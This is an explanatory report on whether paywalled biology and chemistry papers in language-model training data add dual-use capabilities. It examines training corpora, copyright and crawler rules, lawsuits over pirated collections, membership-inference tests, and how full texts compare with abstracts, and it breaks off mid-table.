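# Paywalled scientific papers in AI training data and their effect on dual-use capabilities

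## What a paywall restricts and what a dual-use capability is

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of documents, called its corpus. Developers often include scientific articles in that corpus. Publishers put many of those articles behind a paywall, which limits access to readers who subscribe, buy a copy or hold a licence. Some of the biology and chemistry in them is useful in medicine and industry but could also help someone cause serious harm. This raises the question of whether paywalled papers give a model hazardous knowledge it would not have gained from freely available text, and whether developers should handle those papers differently.

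A large but shrinking share of the literature is paywalled. According to *Total View*, from the academic publishers' trade association STM, the subscription-only share of new articles, reviews and conference papers fell from 70% in 2014 to 54% in 2024. STM's *OA Dashboard* puts the 2025 output at 4.2 million items, of which 44% were free to read on publication. Both counts cover every discipline, so they don't show the share for the areas of biology and chemistry where misuse is a worry.

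### The parts of an article

A research article usually opens with an abstract, a summary of about a paragraph. The main text conventionally starts with an introduction that explains the question, followed by a methods section that describes the materials and procedure, a results section that gives the measurements (often in tables and figures), and a discussion that interprets them. Supplementary files hold material that did not fit, such as longer protocols and further data. The full text is all of this, including the supplementary files.

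A paywall usually hides everything except the abstract and the bibliographic record, but the details vary by journal. According to a copy of PNAS's *FAQ* archived in 2020, the journal lifted its paywall on articles after six months. Non-subscribers could also read the tables of contents and abstracts and search the full texts. Other publishers keep the paywall in place. Palgrave's *Subscription publishing* states that only a journal's subscribers will have access to an article published by subscription. Some journals leave supplementary files open even when the article is paywalled.

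In this report, a paywalled paper is an article whose full text is lawfully available only by subscription, purchase or licence. An article is not paywalled if its author has lawfully posted the complete text in a public repository. A free source is any lawful copy or restatement that needs no subscription, such as an open-access article, a preprint (a version posted before peer review), a thesis, a patent or a review. A paper can therefore be paywalled even if its main finding is available from many free sources.

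A training corpus may include only some parts of a paper. *Bioalignment* (2026) trained models on 6,636 open biology articles from PubMed Central, a free archive run by the US National Library of Medicine. The corpus contained about 22 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers kept the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions and left out the methods sections. A model described as trained on a paper may therefore have been trained only on the parts least likely to contain a procedure.

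### Copyright, crawler rules and secrecy

People often confuse paywalls with three other restrictions. One is copyright, which governs the copying of an article's words and figures, whether or not the article is free to read, but does not cover the science they describe. The US statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Subject matter of copyright*, excludes ideas, procedures, processes and methods of operation from protection. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, adds the underlying facts. A subscriber may therefore restate a paywalled finding in their own words in a free review, and many do.

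It is just as common for an article to be free to read but partly restricted for bulk downloading. PubMed Central's *Copyright Notice* says that many articles in the archive are under copyright, although anyone may read them. It also prohibits systematic downloading from the main site and allows bulk retrieval only for certain sets of articles and through certain services.

Site owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the automated programs that collect web pages, which paths each may or may not fetch. Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022) set out the standard for this file in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*. They call the rules "not a form of access authorization" and point owners who need real control towards measures such as a login. A crawler opt-out is therefore a request that a crawler can ignore. A free article can carry an opt-out, and a paywalled article can go without one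 because the login already stops the crawler.

A paywall does not keep a paper secret, since anyone who pays can read it, as can every student at a subscribing university. Managed access, under which the keeper of data or tools gives them only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, comes much closer to secrecy. Paywalled papers can be famous, with results that textbooks and encyclopedias repeat. Whether a paper is paywalled or free to read does not indicate how hazardous it is, because the choice between subscription and open access determines who pays, whatever the paper contains.

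### Two routes into a model

A paper can reach a model through training. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them so that the model better predicts the next piece of text. Pretraining is the first and largest stage and uses a broad corpus. Continued pretraining extends this to a smaller, chosen body of text, such as a hundred thousand chemistry articles. After training, the model has no stored copy of the paper, so anything it can still reproduce or use from the paper comes from its weights.

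A model can also receive text at run time, when a user uploads a file or a search tool fetches a page. The text enters the model's input alongside the question, but the weights do not change. The text is absent from later sessions unless a user or tool supplies it again.

Researchers test the two routes separately. In a closed-book test the model answers from training alone; in an open-book test it also has documents or search. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compared models trained on ordinary text with models trained on anonymised text, which was meant to teach them language but not facts. In one pair, each with 1.7 billion weights, the ordinary model answered 34.7% of LAMA, a set of factual questions, in a closed-book test, and the model trained on anonymised text answered 3.9%. On a second question set the scores were 33.4% and 1.8%. When the researchers supplied the relevant passages,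 the anonymised models' confidence tracked their accuracy more closely than the ordinary models' did (a calibration error of 0.091 against 0.128). The models were small, with no more than three billion weights, but the results suggest that a model can work from a supplied document even if it recalls almost nothing.

If a developer leaves a paper out of the training corpus, the model can't learn from it during training, but the text can still reach the model in other ways. For example, a subscriber can paste the paper into a prompt.

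Traffic on publishers' sites reflects the same split. Tim Lloyd runs LibLynx, a company that manages access for about 30 scholarly publishers. His *Love, Death & Robots* (Lloyd, 2026) lists three OpenAI crawlers: one gathers text for training, one indexes sites for search answers, and one fetches pages when a user's request calls for them. LibLynx sorted 50 million requests to its publishers from December 2025 and attributed 14% to bots whose identity it could verify. The share was just over half at one American university's open repository. Lloyd attributes the difference to repositories offering full text, while controlled-access sites offer bots little beyond titles and other descriptive metadata. That is plausible, though repositories also have weaker defenses against bots, as Lloyd notes, and the publishers had already screened out some bots before LibLynx counted.

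If ordinary crawling of a paywalled site yields mostly records and abstracts, the full text has to come from somewhere else, such as a licence or a copy on another site. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of the field, states that models train on experimental results from paywalled journals, but provides no measurements to support this.

### Dual-use capability, proxy benchmarks and uplift

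The term "dual use" came to AI from laboratory oversight. In US policy, "dual-use research of concern" means life-science research that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health and safety (quoted in Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*). A dual-use capability is an ability of a model, such as working out why an experiment failed, that serves legitimate science but could also help someone cause serious harm.

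Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to test for capabilities rather than knowledge of listed pathogens, because fixed lists adapt badly to new technology and can give a false sense of security. They would start with the capabilities that could enable harm on the scale of a pandemic. This approach makes the effect of paywalled papers harder to determine. It is possible to check whether a paper contains a particular fact, but a capability may depend on thousands of documents, some free and some paywalled, and no single document contains it.

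Evaluators rarely want to publish questions with dangerous answers, so they use proxy benchmarks, which test knowledge related to a hazard rather than the hazardous knowledge itself. A high score is evidence of hazardous knowledge only to the extent that the two kinds of knowledge are correlated.

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the other resources they have. Pannu and colleagues stress that evaluations should measure what a model adds to existing tools such as search engines. This baseline matters even more for paywalled papers, because a person with a university login can already read them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied people with little training in biology and reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them. "In silico" means that the tasks took place on a computer.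 Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written sources convey poorly.

### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that paywalled papers make models more dangerous combines three claims. The availability claim is that the papers contain knowledge that no free source provides. The learning claim is that a model trained on the papers acquires that knowledge. The uplift claim is that the model's having that knowledge changes what a person could do. Each can be false on its own, and the combined claim is true only if all three hold for the same knowledge.

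Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and an enzyme assay measures how fast. Biochemists commonly describe the result with the Michaelis–Menten equation,

v = k_cat · [E] · [S] / (K_m + [S]),

where v is the speed of the reaction, [E] the concentration of the enzyme and [S] that of the substrate, the substance it acts on. The constant k_cat is the top rate per enzyme molecule, and K_m is the substrate concentration at which the reaction runs at half its top speed.

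Thousands of articles report these constants, often deep in a table. In *Finding the dark matter*, Wei, Ran and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract them from 137,892 full texts, which came from open-access sources and the text-mining services of the publishers Elsevier and Wiley. The extracted data included 89,544 values absent from BRENDA, the standard enzyme database. This shows that full texts contain a great deal that a leading database lacks, which is related to the availability claim but not the same, because some of those texts were open and a value missing from BRENDA may also appear in a free thesis. The availability claim would be true of a K_m that appears only in a table of one paywalled article.

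The learning claim may still be false. The number occurs once in an enormous corpus, so the model may not retain it. The number may also not reach the corpus intact. When Wei and colleagues compared ways of converting articles to plain text, the accuracy of the extracted k_cat values was 0.53 without a dedicated table reader and 0.71 with one. They also had to train a separate program to tell "μ" from "m", since confusing micro with milli changes a constant a thousandfold. Retraining several programs that predict k_cat on the new data improved them all, but those programs received the numbers as a clean table, which is very different from a language model seeing each number once in running text.

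Even if the model reproduces the constant perfectly, its user may still be unable to repeat the assay. In *An empirical analysis of enzyme function reporting for experimental reproducibility*, Halling, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2018) checked 11 recent papers from two leading journals, including their supplementary files, for the details needed to repeat the work. Every paper lacked something critical, though the sample was small and some gaps were worse than others. *Enzyme Databases in the Era of Omics and Artificial Intelligence* cites an earlier analysis which found that 45% of papers give no enzyme concentration, 22% do not fully identify the salts in the buffer, and 11% omit the temperature. Without the enzyme concentration, [E] in the equation above, a reader cannot convert k_cat into a reaction speed. An experienced biochemist can fill such gaps by judgement, or measure the constant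 afresh without needing the paper. A novice is stuck with or without the paper. The paywalled number therefore gives either of them almost no uplift.

Findings about enzyme constants may not apply to hazardous subjects, for which the public evidence is mostly indirect. A matched comparison is an experiment with two models that differ only in whether certain documents were in their training data. No public experiment appears to have done this with paywalled papers and then measured dual-use capability. Existing studies each test only part of the chain of claims. Because they use different papers, models and people, positive results for every claim would still not establish the whole chain for any one body of literature.

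| Kind of study | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of full texts with abstracts, databases and other free sources | The availability claim | Whether a model retains the extra material and whether anyone could use it |
| Matched comparison, including continued pretraining on added papers | The learning claim | Whether free sources would have taught the same, unless the added papers are all paywalled and the free sources stay in both corpora |
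| Pretraining data filtering (removing documents on chosen subjects before training) | The learning claim, for a whole subject | How much paywalled papers contributed, since the filter removes free and paywalled text alike |
| Closed-book proxy benchmark on a finished model | Whether the model has related knowledge | Which documents the knowledge came from |
| Open-book test | What a model does with text supplied at run time | What it acquired in training |
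| Uplift study | The uplift claim, for the model as a whole | Which documents produced the effect |

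## Finding out which papers a model was trained on

The developers of the leading models keep their training data private, so outsiders have to infer what it contains. Published corpora are the strongest evidence, but only for the models trained on them. The evidence for closed models, from roughly strongest to weakest, is court records, the training data summaries that EU law requires, licensing announcements and statistical tests.

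### Published corpora

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, releases its language models together with the text used to train them. *Dolma* (2024) documents the first version of its training corpus, which included text from academic PDFs. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the third version. Of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the pretraining mix, 805 billion (13.6%) come from a crawl of academic PDFs. Papers from arXiv, a free preprint server, add 0.86%, and ordinary web pages make up 76.1%.

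The corpus contains the full text of the PDFs. Ai2 drew the mix from a pool of 101 million PDFs containing 972 billion tokens, or about 9,600 tokens each, many times the length of an abstract. The 13.6% is only a rough guide to the share of journal articles, because Ai2 started its crawler on academic sites and paper repositories but the crawler also picked up other kinds of PDF, and some of the ordinary web pages are articles.

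Ai2's filters cut the collection from 238 million PDFs to 108 million before the final mixing. Among other things, they dropped any document that was more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. Most articles would pass, but a supplementary file of measurements might not.

Ai2's crawler obeyed robots.txt and did not bypass paywalls, so the PDF collection should contain few paywalled papers. It probably contains some, because researchers often post a publisher's PDF on a lab or course page without permission, and a crawler can't easily tell such a copy from a lawful one.

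*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a stricter corpus: eight terabytes of text that is either in the public domain or openly licensed. Its scientific part draws on PubMed Central, on arXiv papers under three open licences, and on the openly licensed portion of peS2o, a collection of papers that derives from both abstracts and full texts. Barring labelling mistakes, this selection leaves out paywalled papers altogether. A model trained on nothing else could know their findings only from free restatements. (Even open licences leave a legal question. In Authors Alliance's *Surprise* (2026), the authors' group points out that no court has squarely decided whether they permit AI training.)

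Some older corpora treated abstracts and full texts separately. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) lists the abstracts of 30 million publications from PubMed, the US index of biomedical literature, and full-text articles from PubMed Central. A subscription-only biology paper would normally have entered the corpus as an abstract. In *SciFive*, Phan, Anibal and colleagues (2021) used the same two sources and named them, so a reader can tell which versions of their model were trained on any full text.

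Published corpora are good evidence of which papers were used to train the models built on them, but those are not the strongest models. *OLMo* (2024) notes that developers often withhold training data even when they release a model's weights. A closed developer may well start from similar web crawls, but it may also have licensed or pirated collections that no open corpus contains.

### Court records and shadow libraries

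Lawsuits are the best source on closed models because they can force a company to hand over internal documents. Most of what is on record about journal articles, however, is plaintiffs' allegations, which deserve far less weight than a judge's findings.

The court findings so far concern books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their work. Publishers Weekly reports that Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, calling its use "highly transformative" and the authors' evidence of harm inadequate. Fair use is a defence for copying that took place, so the ruling is no sign that the books were absent from the training data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had trained on selections from the library it assembled.

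A newer case involves journal articles. In May 2026 Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette and others (2026) sued Meta and its chief executive. Their *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* mainly concerns shadow libraries, websites that give away copyrighted works without permission. The publishers allege that in 2022 Meta downloaded more than two million publications from one of these, LibGen, which also holds articles from Sci-Hub, a pirate collection of scientific papers. They say Meta did not train on that batch, because of "legal limitations". They allege that it downloaded LibGen again in spring 2023 and did train on it, and that its downloads from pirate sites eventually passed 267 terabytes. They also quote a Llama developer who said the team needed content from scientific and medical journals.

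If a court confirms all this, it will be strong evidence that a major developer trained on paywalled papers in bulk. But the terabyte figures measure files, including page images, and give little indication of how much text survived cleaning. The 2022 episode also shows that a company can hold a collection without training on it. The five Elsevier articles that the publishers name as examples cover subjects such as liver tumours and urinary incontinence, so they don't help establish whether the training data included papers on hazardous subjects.

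Hachette, Cengage, Elsevier and Scott Turow (2026) filed a similar *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* against Google in July. Publishers give Google full copies of millions of articles so that Google Scholar, its academic search engine, can index them. The plaintiffs allege that Google trained on works from this and other limited-purpose services. But the internal documents they quote as evidence are about Google Play Books, an e-book shop, so their case is weaker for journal articles than for books.

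Both complaints also allege that paywalled text reaches models through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use. Their main example is Scribd, a subscription library of documents and books. This seems to conflict with traffic data from LibLynx, which suggested that bots on scholarly publishers' sites find little beyond metadata, but the two could both be right. Some websites send the whole article and hide it with a script that a crawler never runs, whereas a journal platform that checks for a subscription first doesn't send the article to the crawler at all. Journal articles are more likely to enter a web crawl through pirate copies on other sites.

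Thirteen publishers have sued Anna's Archive, a shadow library said to host more than 140 million texts (Milliot, 2026). According to the publishers, it has offered AI developers high-speed access in exchange for cryptocurrency. Such access would make it easy for developers to acquire texts in bulk, but its availability doesn't show which developers did so.

None of these disputes was close to ending in late 2026. The suit against Meta has moved from New York to California, where Judge Chhabria ruled on 22 October that it is related to *Kadrey*, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related to Kadrey* (2026). Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* records that the authors in *Kadrey* must wait to appeal. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) states that, as of 5 November, US courts had not settled whether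 training on copyrighted work is lawful. The documents made public during these cases matter more than the outcomes for finding out what a model was trained on.

### Training summaries and missing disclosures

The EU's AI Act requires developers who place general-purpose models on the European market to publish a summary of the training content. The requirement took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Under the European Commission's template, developers must name large public datasets and the internet domains from which they scraped the most text. They have to disclose little more about licensed data than whether they have such licences, and they don't have to list individual works.

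A summary like this could show that a model's corpus included Common Crawl, or that a journal platform was among the most heavily scraped sites, but not whether a particular paper was in the corpus. The developer also writes the summary itself, and readers cannot check it against the data.

A developer that does not mention paywalled papers may still have used them. The publishers allege that Meta stopped identifying its training sources after the first Llama model, and that Google's head of AI told staff in early 2023 to stop sharing such information. If true, these allegations suggest that developers are silent because they stopped disclosing their sources.

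Even a disclosure made in court can be incomplete. In a separate dispute over magazines, Meta identified only nine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used in training. In September 2026 the judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Unless there is good reason to think a list is complete, a work's absence from it is weak evidence that the work wasn't used.

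### Licensing deals

Scholarly publishers have also begun to sell AI companies access to their catalogues. Ithaka S+R, a higher-education consultancy, maintains the public *Generative AI Licensing Agreement Tracker*, which covered six academic publishers, including Wiley, Sage and Taylor & Francis, when it launched in October 2024. Roger Schonfeld, one of its creators, thought there were probably several more undisclosed deals, according to Digital Scholarship's *Publishers are Selling Papers to Train AIs*. HKUST Library's *Tracking the Licensing of Scholarly Content to AI* names Microsoft as one of the buyers. *Outsell AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (Logue, 2026) had recorded more than 90 public deals by June 2026, but it includes all kinds of professional information, so the total doesn't measure the growth of scholarly licensing.

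A deal with a publisher is evidence that a company could lawfully get some of the publisher's text. It doesn't prove that the company's models trained on the publisher's papers, though people often treat it as proof. The contract may cover books rather than journals, or it may be for a search product that only fetches articles at run time. The developer may have signed it after training the model, or bought the text and then filtered much of it out.

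The terms of licensing deals are hard to check. Ithaka S+R records the buyer, type and size of each deal only where that information is available, and it has seen no standard terms emerge, on safety or anything else. A licence for a catalogue also may not cover every paper in it. Boston College Law Library's *Copyright, Author's Rights, and Generative AI* explains that some publishers let each author opt in, while others signed on behalf of all their authors without asking.

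The absence of a licensing deal is even less informative. The publishers suing Meta allege that in early 2023 it discussed raising its budget for licensed data to $200 million, then abandoned the talks and used pirated copies of the same works.

### Asking the model itself

When there are no documents describing a model's training data, researchers can test the finished model. In membership inference, they try to work out from the model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. This relies on models' tendency to respond slightly differently to wording they were trained on than to new wording.

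*DE-COP* (Duarte et al., 2024) turns this into a multiple-choice quiz. The model has to pick the genuine passage from a set that also includes three paraphrases of it. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. A higher score might mean that the model remembers the wording, or just that it can tell human prose from machine prose. The researcher therefore also needs to test the model on texts it cannot have seen, to measure how well it does without memory of the text.

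*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) applied the quiz to paywalled books. It used 34 titles from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of computing and business books that had no licensing agreement with OpenAI. Anyone can read the first 1,500 characters of every chapter and all of chapters one and four for free. The researchers cut the books into passages of about 120 words and quizzed three OpenAI models, putting each passage's four options in all 24 possible orders. They averaged the results to give each book a score, s.

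The main result is a comparison between books published before and after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The statistic is called AUROC, and for books it amounts to

AUROC = P(s_before > s_after) + ½ · P(s_before = s_after),

where s_before is the score of a randomly chosen older book and s_after that of a randomly chosen newer one. A value of 0.5 means the scores do not separate the two groups at all, and 1 means every older book beats every newer one. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, the final sample had 19 older books and 5 newer ones, which makes 95 pairs. Its AUROC of 0.82 on paywalled text means that the older book scored higher in about 78 of them.

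| Model | Paywalled text (95% interval) | Free text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) | 0.64 (0.36–0.93) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) | 0.55 (0.20–0.84) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) | 0.64 (0.39–0.86) |

The standard objection to this kind of test is that older and newer texts differ in ways other than whether the model could have been trained on them. A newer computing book mentions newer software, for example, so a crude program could sort the two groups by vocabulary without using the model. It would get a high AUROC, but that score would not show what the model was trained on.

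Rosenblat and colleagues reply, fairly convincingly, that all four options in a quiz question discuss the same thing in the same period, so period vocabulary shouldn't give the answer away. They also split the books at false, earlier cutoff dates, which gave AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.58 for individual passages, against 0.635 at the real cutoff. When they shuffled the before and after labels, only 1.4% of shuffles matched GPT-4o's score on paywalled text. GPT-4o Mini, which has the same cutoff, showed almost no effect, but this is weaker support than it looks because a smaller model may remember less.

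The bigger problem is that the comparison rests on five newer books, and parts of two of them were available before the cutoff as early-release drafts. If GPT-4o was trained on those drafts, the true separation is larger than reported, but the discovery also shows how hard it is to find texts that a model has certainly not seen. The paper discloses that Tim O'Reilly, one of the three researchers, is chief executive of the publisher and that some of the funding came from the O'Reilly Foundation.

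The results also can't show that GPT-4o's training data came from behind the paywall. The gap between paywalled and free text in the table went away when the researchers compared the last free passage of each chapter with the first paywalled one (0.80 for the free passages, 0.74 for the paywalled). Every book in the sample was also in LibGen, and excerpts may have reached OpenAI through quotations on other sites or through users' queries. The study is decent preliminary evidence that GPT-4o was trained on text from these books, but how that text got into the training data is unknown.

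The test would be harder to run on scientific papers. GPT-4o's books supplied about 457 passages each, and averaging over that many made the signal visible. For single passages, the AUROC on paywalled text was only 0.64. A 5,000-word article has about 40 passages, so a researcher would have to pool many articles and could say little about any one of them. Preprints add another difficulty, because a model that recognises an article's wording may have trained on a lawful free version with nearly the same sentences. The 50 research articles in Duarte and colleagues' benchmark came from arXiv, where everything is free to read.

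The method is also probably becoming less effective. GPT-4o picked the genuine passage 78% of the time even in the newer books, compared with 57% for GPT-4o Mini and 31% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rosenblat and colleagues estimate that the difference between seen and unseen passages could become undetectable once this rate exceeds about 96%. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, and some may already be near that level.

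### Correct answers are weak evidence

A model's correct answer to a question usually doesn't show that the model was trained on a paywalled paper containing the answer. The abstract or a free source may give the same finding, or the model may have inferred the answer from general principles or guessed it. A correct answer points to one particular paper only if the answer is too specific to infer and no other source contains it. Researchers can rarely rule out other sources when nobody outside the company can search the training corpus.

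Long stretches of exact wording in a model's output are better evidence. In their suit against Meta, the publishers report that they gave Llama two sentences from a calculus textbook and it continued the section, much of it word for word. This is hard to explain unless the passage was in the training data, though the passage could have come from any of the copies of this popular textbook online.

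The same complaint also relies on much weaker evidence. When asked about Turow's novel *Presumed Innocent*, Llama generated a statement that its training had included a digital version of the book, and the publishers present this as confirmation. Their complaint against Google makes similar use of Gemini's output about another novel. But a model has no record of its training documents. It generates statements about its training in the same way as any other text, and would quite possibly produce the same claim about a famous book if its training data included only reviews of it.

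## Comparing full text with abstracts and free sources

Researchers can study how often a paywalled paper is the only source of a fact by examining the literature, without access to any model. Many have compared full texts with abstracts, usually to find out whether full texts are worth obtaining and processing, but few have compared the contents of paywalled papers with free sources. Most of the evidence on free sources consists of statistics on how many papers are free, which don't measure how many facts are available for free.

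### What the full text adds to the abstract

The largest comparison covers about 15 million English articles published between 1823 and 2016. Westergaard, Stærfeldt and colleagues (2018), in *A comprehensive and quantitative comparison of text-mining in 15 million full-text articles*, obtained most of them from Elsevier and Springer and the rest from PubMed Central, so the collection must have included a great many paywalled papers. Their program looked for links between genes and diseases, between pairs of proteins, and between proteins and the parts of the cell where they are found. It searched each text for names from a dictionary and counted how often two names, i and j, occurred together:

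C(i,j) = Σ_k (1.0 · d_k + 2.0 · p_k + 0.2 · s_k).

The sum runs over all documents k. The terms d_k, p_k and s_k are 1 if the two names share a document, a paragraph or a sentence, and 0 otherwise. The program then corrected for names that are common everywhere:

S(i,j) = C(i,j)^0.6 · [C(i,j) · C_all / (C_i · C_j)]^0.4,

where C_i and C_j are each name's total count with all partners and C_all is the total for all pairs. A high score means that two names occur together more than their overall frequency would predict.

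The researchers checked these scores against pairs that curators had entered in reference databases. They report the AUC, which here is the chance that a genuine pair scores higher than a false one. Rosenblat and colleagues used the same statistic for paywalled books.

| Link | 10.4 million full texts | Abstracts of the same articles | 16.5 million MEDLINE abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and gene | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
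| Protein and protein | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Protein and part of the cell | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Full text did better on every task, but not by much. The abstracts in MEDLINE, the main biomedical index within PubMed, closed nearly half of the gap for diseases and genes. MEDLINE has more abstracts than the matched set and focuses on biomedicine, so some of what one abstract omits probably appears in another.

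The advantage of full text also depended on how the program counted names that appeared together. When the researchers stopped counting pairs that shared a document but not a paragraph, the gap between full texts and their own abstracts fell from 0.09 to 0.04 for diseases and genes. For pairs of proteins the gap disappeared, and MEDLINE scored slightly higher (0.71 against 0.70). Much of the benefit of full text therefore came from names in different paragraphs of the same article. Such pairs are a statistical hint that the names are related, but the article may not state any relationship between them.

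These results provide little evidence about the availability claim. The genuine pairs came from public databases, so every fact in the test already had a source outside the articles. Westergaard and colleagues also deleted any line that was more than 10% digits, which would have removed many tables of measurements. They regard their gains as a lower limit, because most tools are designed for abstracts and curators may be more likely to record what an abstract mentions. Even so, they expect diminishing returns from adding more text because "the literature is highly redundant".

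*Large-Scale Event Extraction from Literature with Multi-Level Gene Normalization* gives a more direct count. The researchers used a program to extract "events", statements about biomolecular processes such as one protein activating another, from PubMed abstracts and from full texts in PubMed Central. Only 7% of the events in the body of an article also appeared in its own abstract, while 37% appeared in at least one of the available abstracts. The 30-percentage-point difference is a rare measurement of restatement, the repetition of one paper's content in another.

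The other 63% of events appeared in no abstract. That figure is probably too high, because any event the program misread would also have had no match. All the articles were free to read, so the figure measures what abstracts leave out, not the effect of paywalls. Earlier work on narrower subjects also found that abstracts leave out a lot. Westergaard and colleagues cite a study of 3,800 articles about the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in which adding full text raised recall, the share of relevant information that a search finds, from 45% to 95%.

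Abstracts leave out some kinds of information more than others. *The structural and content aspects of abstracts versus bodies of full text* (Cohen, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) found that article bodies have longer sentences and much more material in parentheses than abstracts do. According to *Towards classifying species in systems biology papers using text mining*, practical experimental detail is rare in abstracts but plentiful in methods sections. A model trained on abstracts would therefore learn much more about what researchers found than about how they did it. Full text only partly makes up for this, since Halling and colleagues found critical details missing from every enzyme paper they checked.

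### When more text gets in the way

Full text is also more diluted. In the study of events, article bodies contained 25 events per 100 sentences and abstracts contained 43. For some purposes, the extra text is hardly worth using. *Is searching full text more effective than searching abstracts?* describes an attempt by the US National Library of Medicine to improve a program that suggests subject headings for articles. Full text improved the program modestly after much tuning, and the library had no plans to use it.

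*Are Abstracts Enough for Hypothesis Generation?* (Sybrandt, Carrabba and colleagues, 2018) compared abstracts with full texts as sources for hypothesis generation, the automatic search for useful connections that nobody has yet published. The researchers built two versions of their program, MOLIERE, from the same 1,086,704 articles in PubMed Central. One used the abstracts, with a median of 102 words after cleaning, and the other used the full texts, with a median of 1,594. Both versions contained only material from before 2015. Each then ranked 2,000 pairs of terms, half of them connections that first appeared in 2015 or later and half of them random.

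MOLIERE represents each term as a point in space, placing terms with related meanings close together. Ranking pairs of terms by the distance between their points alone gave an AUC of 0.678 for abstracts and 0.777 for full texts. MEDLINE has about as many words as the full-text collection, spread over 24 million abstracts, yet samples of it reached only 0.604 to 0.638. Longer documents thus helped more than a larger number of short ones, although many MEDLINE entries are little more than a title.

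But the full-text output was less readable, because words such as "gene", "mouse" and "cell" occur in practically every full text and displaced more specific terms. The researchers asked both versions about a protein called OPA1 and a type of immune cell. The best topic from the abstracts began with "MGM1", the name of a closely related protein, while the best topic from the full texts began with "cell". Neither version correctly identified which of two types of immune cell depends on OPA1. A full-text query also took 75 minutes, compared with 100 seconds for abstracts. Sybrandt and colleagues call the overall improvement marginal and suggest building the map of terms from full text but running the queries on abstracts.

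They acknowledge a weakness in their test. They took the "new" connections from a database that covers only abstracts, so a connection could already have appeared in the body of an older article. They think this probably didn't happen often. If it did, part of the full-text version's advantage came from looking up old findings, and its score overstates how many new ones it predicted.

A language model processes text very differently from MOLIERE, and its developer can afford far more computing power, so common words are unlikely to cause the same problems. These studies provide better evidence about the articles than about what a model would learn from them. They show that full texts contain many statements missing from their abstracts, but also a lot of repetition and routine description.

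### Questions that need the full text

LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about biology papers, was written to test for facts that the papers' abstracts do not contain. It is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of tests of practical research skills. Developers also use LitQA2 in safety evaluations. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, includes runs with and without the source papers supplied.

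For *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024), experts wrote questions whose answers had to be in the main body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally would appear only once in the scientific literature. The writers therefore concentrated on obscure intermediate findings from very recent papers. In a hypothetical case, a finding in the abstract might be that a mutation makes yeast grow more slowly, and the experts might ask how a second strain, which the researchers used only as a check, behaved in one of the figures. The team then discarded any question that an existing AI system or a human tester could answer from another source.

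The questions were hard even for people who could get past paywalls, because a fact that appears in a single paper is hard to find. Skarlinski and colleagues gave the questions to testers who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in biology or a related science. The testers had about a week, could use any online tools and their institutions' journal subscriptions, and were paid for each correct answer. They got 67.7% right on average.

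Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, present a successor, LitQA3, with 168 questions that require a written answer. They instructed the experts to make sure no other source gave the answer, and reviewers checked this. LABBench2 also has 121 questions on patents and 125 on supplementary files. Both kinds of document evidently contain plenty of facts of their own, so patents do more than repeat journal articles.

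LitQA2 and LitQA3 show that facts found only in full texts are common enough to fill a benchmark. They don't show what share of a paper's facts this is, because the question writers looked for such facts and discarded the rest. The questions are also unrepresentative because the writers preferred very recent papers, whose findings review authors and database curators have had little time to repeat. The papers didn't have to be paywalled, so a model that answers a question correctly without documents may have trained on the full text of an open-access article.

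### How much of biology and chemistry is free

Counts of open-access articles differ a lot because the people who compile them define fields and open access differently. They agree, though, that chemistry is less open than biology.

*Snapshot 2024* (2025), which uses the public index OpenAlex, reports that 52% of life science publications from 2024 were open by May 2025. The share was 38% in the physical sciences, a category that combines chemistry with physics, engineering and other fields. Both shares may rise as publishers release articles after a delay and authors post copies. Evans and Botcharova (2025), in *Open Access*, give Elsevier's own estimate for the life sciences as 39% for 2023, up from 33% in 2020. Elsevier may be using a narrower definition.

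*Does Open Access Foster Interdisciplinary Citation?* (2024) separates chemistry from the other physical sciences. In its dataset, 125,545 of 178,741 chemistry papers and 32,101 of 69,339 biology and biochemistry papers were not open. If all the others were free in some form, the open shares were 30% for chemistry and 54% for biology and biochemistry. The share was 75% for molecular biology and genetics, so "biology" covers fields with very different levels of access.

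*The Nexus of Open Science and Innovation* (2024) gives lower figures for the whole of OpenAlex, which includes decades of older work.

| Count | Biology | Chemistry |
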